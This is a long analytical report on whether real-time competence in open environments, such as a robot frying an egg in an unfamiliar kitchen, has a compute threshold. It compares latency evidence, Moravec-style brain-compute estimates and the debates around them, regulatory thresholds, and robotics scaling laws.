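# Compute thresholds for AI that acts in real time in open environments

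## What a compute threshold for real-time competence means

A compute threshold is an amount of computation at which an AI system's abilities or its developers' legal obligations change. Forecasters use these thresholds to guess when machines will gain an ability, and legislators use them to decide which developers must report to a regulator. This report is about the ability to act competently in environments that keep changing and that nobody has prepared, as people do when they drive in an unfamiliar town or cook in someone else's kitchen. It is reasonable to ask whether some amount of computation is enough for that ability, but the question has no answer until we specify which quantity to count and what "threshold" means.

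### Totals and rates

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, roughly as in scientific notation. (The legal definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the glossary of the EU's AI Act, also counts assignments, which store a value.) Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a large body of data, and training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes.

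FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine computes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Policy papers use both units, under abbreviations that are easy to mix up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS, where the S stands for "per second", as the capacity of a computing cluster. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

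A total compute figure doesn't specify how quickly the operations must be done. A developer who needs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model can run one A100 for a week or seven for a day and get much the same model either way. But a moving robot has to make each decision in time to act on it. If its model needs *C* operations to turn one camera image into one movement, and its chip sustains *R* operations per second, each decision takes at least *C*/*R* seconds. If the scene changes significantly in less time than that, the decision comes too late.

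The full delay is longer than *C*/*R*. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines latency as the time from capturing a sensor measurement to the matching command taking effect, which includes delays from the camera, preprocessing, network and motors as well as the model. Latency has to fit the control rate, which is the number of new commands a controller must issue per second, measured in hertz (Hz). At 50 Hz, a command is due every 20 milliseconds.

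Current robot models miss that deadline by a wide margin. The usual kind is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 76 milliseconds for one round of action generation on a high-end graphics card, by which time three commands have fallen due. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) cite a best figure of 321 milliseconds for the larger OpenVLA, after its engineers had optimised it for speed. A faster chip would not reduce network delay, which they put at 13 milliseconds for π0 running on a remote computer, even over a wired connection in perfect conditions.

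Roboticists work around the mismatch by having the model output a chunk of movements lasting half a second to two seconds, and compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, so the arm keeps moving smoothly. But according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the model can't respond to anything that happens during a chunk; only the low-level motor controllers can, and they hold the commanded position even when they shouldn't.

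So a threshold for this ability could be set on total training compute, on operations per second while the system acts, or on both. More training compute usually goes into a larger model, which needs more operations per decision. On the same chip, the larger model may therefore make better decisions but take longer to make them. Black, Galliker and Levine expect the chips that robots carry to improve, but they also expect the best robot models to grow.

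### An egg in a strange kitchen

An open environment is a setting that nobody prepared for the machine, with objects, people and events absent from its training. An example is a kitchen that a robot has never entered, where it has to fry an egg. The pan could be in any drawer, the hob might be gas or induction, and a child may walk in. For systems that classify things, *AI Autonomy* (2022) defines a world as closed if every class that turns up in use also appeared in training, and open otherwise. A factory cell is close to a closed world, while *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes homes as unstructured and full of unseen objects.

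Developers can test for openness directly. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a successor of π0 in three real homes that were not in its training data, where it consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. But these tasks put little time pressure on the robot, since dishes on a counter mostly stay where they are and a pause of a few seconds only delays the work by that long.

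Real-time competence means succeeding at a task in a world that keeps changing while the machine computes. When a robot fries an egg, the butter browns and the white sets whether or not the robot has finished computing. Some events are much quicker. An egg that rolls off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, and a single pass of OpenVLA would take three-quarters of that time.

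*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) pointed out that researchers often apply the standard mathematics of learning by trial and error as if the environment stood still while the agent (the program that chooses the actions) decides what to do next. Many robot simulators also advance the simulated physics only after the agent returns an action, so an agent can score well no matter how slow it is. In a corrected setup, the environment advances by one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted, or a default, usually doing nothing, if there is none. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) notes that time spent thinking then reduces the agent's progress in the world.

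Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* that if the interval between updates is long enough, the agent always finishes before the next one, and the real-time task becomes an ordinary turn-based one. Whether a task is real-time therefore depends on the machine as well as the task, which matters for any compute threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general models of autumn 2026, can handle objects through a robot arm without task-specific training, but *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that a real-world task can take it about 20 minutes, including repeated attempts and corrections. At that speed, almost anything on a hot stove puts the system under time pressure. A controller that responds in 50 milliseconds has ample time for most of the frying, and its remaining difficulty is that the kitchen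 is unfamiliar.

An environment can be open without putting an agent under time pressure, and the reverse is also possible. A programming agent that repairs an unfamiliar codebase works in an open environment, but the files do not change while it computes. The video game Snake has only a few fixed rules, but the snake never stops moving. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested language models on Snake and two other simple games that advance at a fixed rate. Agents that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when each game step lasted long enough to generate 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces), and 0.05 when it lasted long enough for only 4,000. At the speed the researchers measured, generating 4,000 tokens takes around three minutes, so these agents failed at a game that moved once every three minutes. Newer models are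 better than these 2025 ones, but catching an egg requires far faster reactions than these games did.

Any estimate of the compute needed also depends on whether "succeeding" means completing a task or completing it without a safety event. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites results from RT-Safe, a test that runs the same tasks with the world paused and with the world moving. Agents completed about as many tasks either way (91.3% and 94.1%). But when the world moved, they collided with things 12 times as often, and the share of tasks they completed without a safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

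### Slow, or badly trained?

A machine that fails a real-time task may have been too slow, or it may be unable to do the task at any speed. To separate the two, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small visual games. In one, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys drift about the screen. The experimenters can run each game live, slow its clock, or freeze it until the agent acts, keeping everything else the same. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games live, 17% at a quarter of normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth, and 75% with the game frozen. Letting it reason longer raised its score from 58% to 75% on frozen games but only from 8% to 9% on live ones, because the extra reasoning took up game time. One of the experimenters, who was new to the games, passed 9 of a sample of 20.

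That is good evidence that speed is the main limit on the strongest general models, at least in screen games. The same conclusion does not apply to weaker models. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, passed 1% of the live games and only 2% of the versions that needed no real-time action.

Real-time competence also depends on training, and the kind of training may matter more than the amount. Schneider and colleagues trained several copies of a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on Snake. At the tightest time limit, a copy that had practised on a paused game earned 0.02 of the available reward. A copy that had practised on a moving game, with new observations arriving while it reasoned and the pace rising gradually, earned 0.85, and 0.60 on a variant it had not practised. They measured time in tokens, so faster hardware didn't contribute to the gain, and both copies had the same model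 size and number of training steps. Neither FLOP nor FLOP/s explains the difference. Snake is a very small environment, though, and this result doesn't show that the same training would close the gap in a kitchen.

### Necessary, sufficient and regulatory thresholds

The claim that real-time competence has a compute threshold can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

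One claim is that the ability is impossible below a certain amount of compute. A single system that does the job with less would refute this necessary threshold. The threshold is also hard to state without specifying the methods available at the time. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which would make any minimum uncertain by about an order of magnitude. Run-time minimums also depend on the method. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it produced small image-matching scripts that clicked the drifting keys within 200 milliseconds, and its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. Calculating the necessary speed from the compute needed to run the large model at every step would have given the wrong number, because the scripts did the fast part of the work.

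The second claim is that the threshold is sufficient, meaning that the ability appears soon after that much compute becomes available. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data and algorithms beside compute as the technical inputs to AI, and states that compute alone does not determine capability. The claim is therefore best read as a prediction that once researchers can afford powerful enough machines, they will soon find the data and methods. It has to specify how soon, or no delay could count against it. If the necessary compute is available but the ability has not appeared, the unused compute is a compute overhang, which a new method could exploit at once.

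The third claim is that the law applies above that amount of compute. A regulatory threshold is a decision, so it can be well or badly placed but not true or false. According to a recital in *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk, and Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter" for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. A rough correlation is enough for that. A legislator who wants early warning would set the threshold well below the amount of compute at which the dangerous ability is likely to appear. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, is therefore not an official estimate of when a model becomes able to do anything in particular, though readers sometimes take it for one.

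### Governance-relevant systems

A system is governance-relevant when its abilities are great enough that governments would want to be notified of it or to impose duties on its developer. Heim and Koessler describe two ways this can happen. Someone could use the system's abilities, such as automated hacking, to cause large-scale harm, or so many people could come to rely on it that its failures would affect a whole society. The AI Act's definitions allow for both, since "systemic risk" can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

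Real-time competence is only loosely related to whether a model qualifies. A model as strong as GPT-6 Astra qualifies through its ability at desk work, regardless of how well it handles physical tasks. A single robot that fries eggs in unfamiliar kitchens would not qualify, but a model that runs a million such robots might, because of its reach. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised systems, such as military ones, could pose major risks with little computation. The research group Epoch AI puts the training of π0.5 at 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

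### Where the views part

The literature contains three views of what limits real-time competence. The oldest is that hardware is the limit. In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) wrote that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive, and he estimated the human brain's computing rate at about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). A newer view is that training scale matters most. It rests on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its training compute, size or data, so it naturally measures compute as a total rather than a rate. The third view is that something else is scarce, perhaps data from robots, methods or hands. Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically train on about 1% of the compute that frontier models in other fields use, and concludes that compute "doesn't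 seem to be the blocker". The three views differ on whether anyone can estimate the required compute in advance, and on how long the ability lags once that compute is affordable. They differ most on what would happen if every robotics laboratory got a hundred times more compute tomorrow. On the hardware view, competent robots would follow fairly soon, provided the extra computation runs on the robot in time to act. On the training view, they would follow once someone had used the extra compute for a much larger training run. On the third view, not much would change.

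## The view that hardware sets the date

If computing power is what holds robots back, the threshold is a rate of computation. Forecasters have mostly estimated it from the human brain, the only system known to manage driving, cooking and catching a falling egg. But neurons don't execute instructions, so nobody can directly measure a brain's operations per second. Each estimate needs a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computation, and Moravec derived his from the eye.

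### The retina as a yardstick

By the late 1990s, thirty years of work on computer vision had given roboticists a rough idea of how much computing power a robot needs to see in real time. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the requirements in MIPS. Tracking a white line in live video took 1 MIPS, following a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles did, took 10, and following a road took 100. He expected a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings to need 1,000 MIPS, and finding objects in a cluttered bin to need 10,000. Programs could already do the bin task, but they took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. At 10,000 MIPS they would take under four seconds. A hardware threshold plainly exists in a case like this, because the program already works and is only too slow for a robot to use.

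To get from there to human performance, Moravec needed a place where a nervous system and a working program did the same job at the same pace. The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, comes close. Its 100 million or so neurons feed the million fibres of the optic nerve, and on Moravec's account each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina gets through about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. The rest is multiplication:

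- One image takes 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 10⁸ instructions.
- The retina handles ten images a second, so matching it takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The first two steps are roughly fair comparisons, since the program and the retina take in similar images and have the same tenth of a second to process each one. Most of the later dispute is about the third step's assumption that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina.

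The result also depends on good software. A computer running 10¹⁴ instructions a second has only 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. That makes Deep Blue worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two figures consistent. But the check adds little, because he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If Deep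 Blue had needed ten times the power, a third would have sounded plausible too.

Anders Sandberg, who worked on computational neuroscience, criticised the scaling step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges between Moravec and his readers. He argued that the retina is flat and highly standardised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, which make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. This smaller multiplier lowers Moravec's figure to between 10¹² and 10¹³, although Sandberg took it to mean that the figure was too small. He separately calculated a figure of 10¹⁶ from the number of links between columns of cortical cells and how often they carry signals.

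Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so natural selection should favor the most computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He granted that the retina might be unrepresentative and that he didn't know whether this made his estimate of 10¹⁴ too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision matters a great deal to survival, so evolution may have packed it unusually tightly, in which case the estimate is too high. But deeper parts of the brain don't have those constraints and may have evolved better designs, which would make it too low.

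### From a rate to the 2020s

To predict a date from a required computing speed, a forecaster must also assume a price. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much on imitating one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

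Robotics programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would happen by 2016 at the fastest of the three rates, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest. Moravec predicted that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

That forecast was about hardware, though readers have often taken it to be about robots. He allowed more time for competence. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computing power is slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the peaks to be flooded "within another half century", or by about 2048. Skill in moving about the world comes last because evolution has worked on it longest, so a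 machine has to match people at something they do well.

The estimate had already risen by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled starting in 1974 with 10¹² operations a second, based on a count of switching events in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³. Scaling by volume in the 1990s gave 10¹⁴. The forecast date barely changed, because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected. A hundredfold error in the threshold shifts the date by about seven years if computers double in power every year, and by about thirteen if they take two years. Much of the method's appeal is that even a poor estimate of the brain's computing power gives a tolerable date for the hardware.

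### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's evidence that faster computers lead to better robots is the history of his own field. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program ran on a machine of about 1 MIPS throughout. Early laboratories had some of the largest computers of their day. As funding shrank and the number of researchers grew, they bought cheaper machines with the same power. Such a machine was a shared computer costing $100,000 in the early 1980s, a $10,000 workstation a few years later, and a $1,000 personal computer by 1990. After that researchers had no reason to buy anything slower, and the power available to each program began to double every year. Robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s they were driving across country.

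Many in the field disagreed with Moravec about the cause. His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. McCarthy joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The economist Robin Hanson accepted that the history was suggestive but asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of progress. If it is the typical researcher's, Hanson wrote, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it is the fastest machine available to any researcher, Moravec would have to show that nobody had more than 1 MIPS, but some AI laboratories had Connection Machines, which linked thousands of small processors.

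In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. As for firing people, he estimated that moving all the computers to 1% of the laboratories would gain about seven years, but that the political fallout would cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the move would be a net gain even with that cut.

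Moravec built a small model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS, double in power every year, and reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If half the researchers leave and the rest get computers twice as fast, they reach that power in year 19. If only ten researchers remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, they reach it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in 14 years, because many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

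In Moravec's model, success comes at the later of two dates, one when machines are fast enough and one when people have run enough experiments. The retina calculation helps estimate only the first. Hanson said the model needed a formula for how quickly researchers make successful trials, given their number and their machines. Without one, and if adding workers never became inefficient, the best plan would be to stop all research until hardware became cheap and then hire millions of people. Moravec's considered position was more modest than his article's. He thought computing power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of 1998, but he expected other bottlenecks to appear if a few researchers received a vast amount of it overnight.

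Hanson also doubted that the examples were representative. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved along with processors, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they already thought processor speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems they believed needed more knowledge, and progress in chess is not evidence about those problems. Moravec conceded part of Hanson's point when he answered that intuitive skill requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

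Hanson's criticism is weaker for real-time competence than for AI as a whole. A slow processor makes it impossible to see and move in time, as the bin-picking programs showed. But a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also needs knowledge, such as which drawer probably holds the frying pan.

### Better numbers for the brain

Later writers recalculated both the price and the computing rate in Moravec's estimate. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, converted his 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using an empirical relation between the two measures. At 2015 prices, that much computing cost about $3 an hour. Grace saw no reason why a machine brain would have to cost as little as $1,000. A $1,000 machine used 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and a person's work is worth hundreds of times that. A computer that ran day and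 night for three years, replacing a worker paid $50 an hour, would be worth buying at about $1 million. At that price, the hardware becomes affordable a little over a decade before Moravec's date. Measured against the cost of a person paid $100 an hour, hardware passed his threshold in about 2009.

Grace observed that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Robots in 2015 were nowhere near that. But other estimates of the brain's computing power were far higher than Moravec's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the emulation has to include. A brain's worth of computing in 2015 therefore cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion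 an hour, and the possible dates for it to become competitive spanned about half a century. Grace pointed out that if that whole period passed without a robot revolution, this would rule out the view that hardware is nearly all that matters.

The most thorough attempt to narrow the range is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith puts the most trust in a method based on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. A typical neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, far less often than many earlier estimates assumed, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.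 Modelling when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, adds an amount in the same range. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals don't push the total much higher.

Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ falls within that range, but his method looks weaker than it did in 1998. Carlsmith notes that the retina, besides detecting edges and motion, anticipates where moving objects will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The multiplier from retina to brain could be anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, synapses or energy. This gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain using Moravec's retina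 figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ using the neural networks. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight, because those networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and puts less than a 10% chance on more than 10²¹ being necessary. Carlsmith compares the exercise to working out how many bricks a bridge would take by studying a steel one. The study might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but it can't rule out that 50,000 would also be enough. Brain-based figures are therefore evidence about how much run-time compute would be sufficient if someone found the software, but almost no evidence about how much is necessary. They also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, either of which can limit a machine that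 has FLOP/s to spare.

### From running a brain to training one

Someone still has to produce the software. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, expected this to happen on large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything a robot could carry. They would learn from big sets of examples and copy the results into ordinary robots. He was right about the arrangement, but his ratio was much too low. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. If training needs far more compute than running the trained system, a forecast based on the compute needed to run a brain will be too early.

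Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, therefore moved the brain comparison from running to training. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain and how many examples it would take to train a network of that size, then multiplies the two to get a total in FLOP. Because nobody knew which comparison was right, she took a weighted average of several. One of the higher ones adds up all the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Cotra then estimated when developers would be able to afford each total. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

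Those dates now look late. A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to one estimate. Cotra expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 30% more productive every year, but the actual improvement was about 200%. Combined with the growth in computing itself, effective compute (the amount available, adjusted for how well developers can use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had projected, a gap that compounds to more than 200-fold over five years. The biological part of the model held up better. Removing all the comparisons except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the forecast. But Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which could arrive as software that never has to act in real time, so even an accurate date for it would not establish when a robot can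 cook.

Jacob Cannell uses a simpler model that does cover animals moving about in the world. It treats capability as proportional to *C* × *T*, where *C* is the computation a system performs per unit of time and *T* is how long it has trained or, for an animal, how long it has had to learn. A human brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second accumulates roughly 10²⁵ operations over 30 years. Cannell's figures for other systems include 10¹⁷ for a honey bee, 10¹⁹ for a lizard, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. He argues that ranking brains and networks by this product puts them in about the same order as ranking them by intelligence. He extrapolated the growth of training runs to predict machines as capable as people between 2026 and 2032.

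The pattern fits language models fairly well but robots badly. Epoch AI's figure for the compute used to train π0.5, the model that put dishes in the sink in unfamiliar homes, is about 30 times Cannell's figure for a cat and three times his figure for a raven. Yet a cat can chase a mouse through a house it has never entered, which is far beyond π0.5. Cannell did expect robots to lag, because a robot's computer has to move data quickly on little power and because capable bodies are expensive. He also limits the model to flexible, efficient networks with enough data to learn from. These qualifications are reasonable, but they provide most of the explanation for real-time competence, and the product of compute and time adds rather little.

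### Does the comparison date anything?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) uses imaginary conversations with Moravec and his successors to argue that all of these forecasts make the same mistake. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that forecasts based on computation sound more plausible only because people know less about how brains compute.

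On this view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. The brain doesn't fill the gap, because it shows only how much computing power evolution needed with its own methods. Supply is rising, and the requirement falls as knowledge grows, so the two meet at some point, but forecasters can't work out when from supply alone.

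Yudkowsky thinks the brain figure overstates how much computation a mind needs. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does at the speed of perception can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence, and the brain compensates by running enormous numbers of cells in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, while the reverse often fails. A good enough designer could therefore build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain uses. Moravec had told Sandberg much the same thing, that brains are limited to very slow components and robots aren't. The point applies especially to real-time tasks, because only a limited number of sequential steps fit before the deadline.

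Yudkowsky's essay is less fair to Moravec's record. It says he predicted strong AI for about 2010, based on an estimate of 10¹³ operations a second, which supercomputers reached in 2008. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted what seems to be the source, a passage from Moravec's 1988 book. There, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Another commenter, gwern, read Moravec as saying that serious research can start once the hardware is cheap.

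The watt analogy also fits some steps of the brain argument better than others. For his retina calculation, Moravec took a job that both neurons and chips can do, detecting edges ten times a second, and measured what the chip needs. That calculation doesn't depend on neurons and chips computing alike. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the next step, where a ratio measured on one job has to hold for every other job the brain does, including those nobody has written a program for.

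Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, answered Yudkowsky by pointing to the history of the field. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Shulman wrote that hardware accounts for more of the progress than growth in human effort does, on plausible ways of dividing the credit. Hardware also contributed to some of the software progress, because faster machines let researchers run more experiments and use methods that were previously impractical. Forecasters should therefore pay most attention to compute, the input that changes most, while also tracking people and time.

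The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a steady stream of new algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean ideas contribute little. She asked whether any reasonable advantage in computing power would let the chess-style search of earlier decades match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, or whether a 1960s chatbot could be scaled up into GPT-3.

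Shulman pointed to experiments that run old and new software on old and new machines, and Christiano described one on chess. To win the 1995 computer chess championship, a modern program would have needed about a fiftieth of the computing power that the actual winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware matters more. But software matters more when the target is the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs stop improving long before they reach it, however fast the computer. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps it, and that new algorithms contribute mainly by extending that range.

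If that is right, Shulman's reply defends less of the hardware view than it seems to. Compute can be a good guide to the speed of progress as long as researchers keep finding methods that can use it. According to Astral Codex Ten, they did so through 2026 without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky had expected. But this doesn't mean that AI will reach human competence when its compute matches the brain's. Cannell, who sided with Shulman in the same discussion, thought that hardware was already at or near parity with the brain and that most of the remaining uncertainty was about software. If one counts an instruction as a FLOP, a single A100 chip at full speed exceeds Moravec's figure. Anyone who still attributes the missing robots to a shortage of hardware therefore has to argue either that the brain computes much more than Moravec estimated or that the shortage is in the compute used for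 training.

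## The view that training scale sets the date

A forecaster who thinks robots lack training can train robot models on several compute budgets, measure how often each one fails, and extend the curve to the failure rate the job allows. Because the measurements come from robots rather than brains, nobody has to convert neurons into arithmetic. The measurements also take account of software, since each curve belongs to a particular training method, and anyone can check the forecast by training a larger model. In terms of Carlsmith's bridges, this approach estimates the bricks in a long brick bridge by counting those in several short ones, instead of studying a steel bridge. Epoch AI's Direct Approach applies the idea to AI in general, using scaling laws to bound the compute needed to train a transformative model, a quantity Cotra had estimated from biology.

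### Solving a scaling law for compute

For a robot's failure rate, the scaling law can be written as

*F* = *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ + *E*

Here *F* is the share of attempts that fail and *C* is total training compute in FLOP. The exponent *b* determines how quickly failures fall as compute grows. *A* sets the height of the curve and depends on the task and the model's design. The floor *E* is the share of attempts that would still fail however much compute went into the same method, perhaps because the cameras miss something or the training data doesn't cover some situations.

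Rearranging gives the compute at which the robot reaches a required failure rate:

*C* = (*A* / (*F* − *E*))¹ᐟᵇ

If the required rate is at or below *E*, there is no solution, and that method will not get there on any budget.

In an example with invented numbers, a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP fails half the time when it cooks in unfamiliar kitchens, and buyers will accept a failure rate of 5%.

| Exponent *b* | Floor *E* | Extra compute needed | Total training compute |
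|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 times | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.20 | 0 | 100,000 times | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.10 | 0 | 10 billion times | 10³¹ FLOP |
| 0.25 | 4% | 4.5 million times | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 0.25 | 5% | no amount is enough | none |

Lowering the exponent from 0.25 to 0.20 multiplies the required compute by ten, and lowering it to 0.10 multiplies the compute by a million. A floor of 4%, which would be hard to notice in a robot that still fails half the time, multiplies the compute by about 450. The dates vary less than the compute figures. If affordable training compute grew tenfold every two years (also an invented figure), the compute in the first three rows would become affordable in 8, 10 and 20 years.

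### What the exponents look like for robots

The broadest attempt to measure these exponents is Sartor and Thompson's (2024) meta-analysis, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. They screened 327 papers, found some comparison of scales in 13% of them, and fitted a separate curve to each of the 214 comparisons that had at least three data points. Power laws fitted much better than straight lines. When the input was the amount of data, the typical power law explained 93% of the variation, compared with 60% for the typical straight line. This is weaker support for power laws than it appears, because many of the comparisons had only a few points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through most sets of three points.

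The average exponent was 0.276 for data, 0.246 for model size and 0.141 for compute. Using the medians, which are lower, Sartor and Thompson calculate that halving the failure rate takes about 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the compute.

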